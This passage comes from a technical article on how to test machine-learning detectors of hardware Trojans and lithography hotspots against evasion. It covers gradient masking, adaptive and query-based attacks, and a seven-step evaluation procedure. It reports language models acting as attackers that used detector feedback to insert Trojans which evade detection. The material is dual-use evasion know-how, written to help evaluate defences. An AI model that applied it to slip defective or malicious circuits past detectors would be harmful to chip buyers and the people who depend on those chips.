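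The defence has a bigger drawback on the second benchmark, TRIT-TC, where the Trojans are tiny. A typical circuit there has about 1,600 clean wires and six Trojan wires. At the average rates, false alarms would rise from about 66 to 235 per circuit, and an engineer would have to find the Trojan among them.

Hasegawa and colleagues also present a theorem that R-HTDetector identifies every example their attack can produce. The theorem assumes that the one-wire attack always finds the worst alteration, and that a network trained on the original wire and the worst version also recognises everything in between. For example, if a Trojan wire has two logic inputs nearby and its worst version has eight, the network must also recognise a version with five. Neural networks often do this but aren't guaranteed to, and the drop from 94.9% to 74.4% under attack suggests that the assumptions often fail.

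The protection may be weaker than these figures suggest, because it is unclear whether the researchers made new attacks against R-HTDetector. The attack also used only 16 replacement patterns. A fuller test would include attacks that rebuild whole regions of a circuit, such as *NetDeTox*.

The more recent defence in *TrojanGYM* relies mainly on more training data. The original GNN4TJ was trained on 23 public designs, while the new version uses 884 clean designs and 3,536 copies in which a language model inserted Trojans of four types. A single network trained on all of these still found none of the 14 earlier Trojans. Combining four networks, each trained on one type, raised this to seven. The reported detection rate of 60% excludes one type of Trojan, which the networks could hardly distinguish from clean circuits.

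None of those training examples came from an attack on the detector itself, so this is not adversarial training in the sense used above. The detector's feedback also helped some attackers much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving up to the fourth attempt, while GPT-4 stopped improving after the second, at an evasion rate of 25%. A defence tested only against a weak attacker can therefore look much safer than it is, even with the same number of queries.

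A customer can also examine a closed detector before buying it. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026), in *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*, describe how to do this using only queries, by measuring how much the output changes when the input features change slightly. One of their networks classified every test gate correctly as Trojan or clean, but its output was about four times as sensitive to small changes for Trojan gates as for clean ones. This sensitivity is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure how often an attack would succeed, because they altered the numerical features directly and most such alterations correspond to no real circuit.

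### When a defence only hides the gradient

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without removing any of the detector's errors. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a situation where a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples.

In an invented case, a vendor takes the logit $u$, the number from which the detector calculates its probability, and multiplies it by 100:

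$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100u}}$$

Multiplying $u$ by 100 raises the hotspot probability of a clip with $u = 0.5$ from 0.62 to a value so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The calculated gradient is then zero at every pixel, so the gradient attack cannot rank SRAFs. A score search has the same difficulty, because every SRAF that leaves the clip well inside the hotspot class returns a probability of 1. But the sign of $u$ has not changed for any clip, so every disguise that worked before still works. A label-only search performs exactly as before, and an attacker with the weights can remove the factor of 100.

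*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of unhelpful gradient. The examples and remedies in this table show how these apply to a hotspot detector.

| Kind of gradient | How it could arise | How a tester could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered: missing or incorrect | The detector rounds its DCT coefficients | Calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding |
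| Stochastic: different on each run | The detector shifts each clip by a random amount | Average the gradient over many shifts |
| Vanishing or exploding: too small or too large to use | The detector multiplies its logit by 100 | Attack the logit instead of the probability |

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) reports that input changes such as random shifts can be effective against weak attacks but are less effective against more sophisticated ones.

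Training can also cause masking by accident. The curvature penalty is small when two nearby gradients are almost equal, including when both are close to zero. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the loss around each clip while leaving a steep change slightly further away, which an attacker could still reach by inserting a whole SRAF. There is no evidence that this happened to Pan and colleagues' detector, but their experiments could not have revealed it.

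If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, that suggests gradient masking, since an attacker with the weights could also run the black-box attack. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that masking and real improvement can occur together. A defence that withstands the gradient attack well and the black-box attack fairly well may have some of both.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives further signs of gradient masking: an attack that takes many small steps does not beat a single-step attack, or a looser limit on changes does not increase the success rate. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* adds another sign, which is that a white-box attack does not beat a transfer attack from a similar surrogate.

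A short list of candidates can produce the same signs as masking, as it probably did on the undefended Network B. A tester can tell the two apart by replacing the gradient's shortlist with 180 legal SRAFs chosen at random. If the random shortlist works just as well, the gradient contains no useful information. If the gradient's shortlist works better but an exhaustive search works better still, the shortlist is probably too short.

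### A test procedure

A test of a hotspot detector could combine these checks as follows:

1. **Fix the rules.** Choose the threshold, the legal edits and a limit such as 20 changes before testing. Run every attack on the same 500 held-out hotspots that the detector finds, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Report the false alarm rate as well, since a detector that flags everything can't be fooled.
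2. **Run an adaptive gradient attack.** Design it with full knowledge of the defence, and make new adversarial clips against the final network. Repeat it with a longer shortlist and with a random one.
3. **Search by score.** Report the success rate after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 32,000 queries per clip. The last figure allows an exhaustive search to place all 20 SRAFs. At 53 milliseconds per query, 500 clips would take at most ten days on one machine.
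4. **Search by label.** Use the same budgets. Try single SRAFs first, then look for a crowded version that passes and remove SRAFs from it.
5. **Test transfer.** Make clips on the undefended version of the network and on a surrogate trained on the detector's answers, then submit each clip once.
6. **Add a random control.** Insert the same number of SRAFs at random legal positions and record how often the answer changes.
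7. **Simulate every success.** Count only clips that still have the defect. If an attack has repaired a clip, let it continue, because a supplier with a simulator would do the same.

The most important result is the share of clips that at least one attack disguises while simulation confirms that the defect is still there. If a gradient attack and a score search each succeed on 30% of clips, the combined figure could be from 30% to 60%, depending on how many clips both attacks disguise. A vendor whose weights might leak needs this combined figure, but the separate figures are still useful because a vendor worried about customers who can only submit designs needs the query-attack figure.

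Netlists need an equivalence check instead of a lithography simulation, and Trojans also need a test that activates the trigger. The random control should use function-preserving rewrites chosen without the detector's output, because random gate replacements alone got many stolen circuits past GNN4IP.
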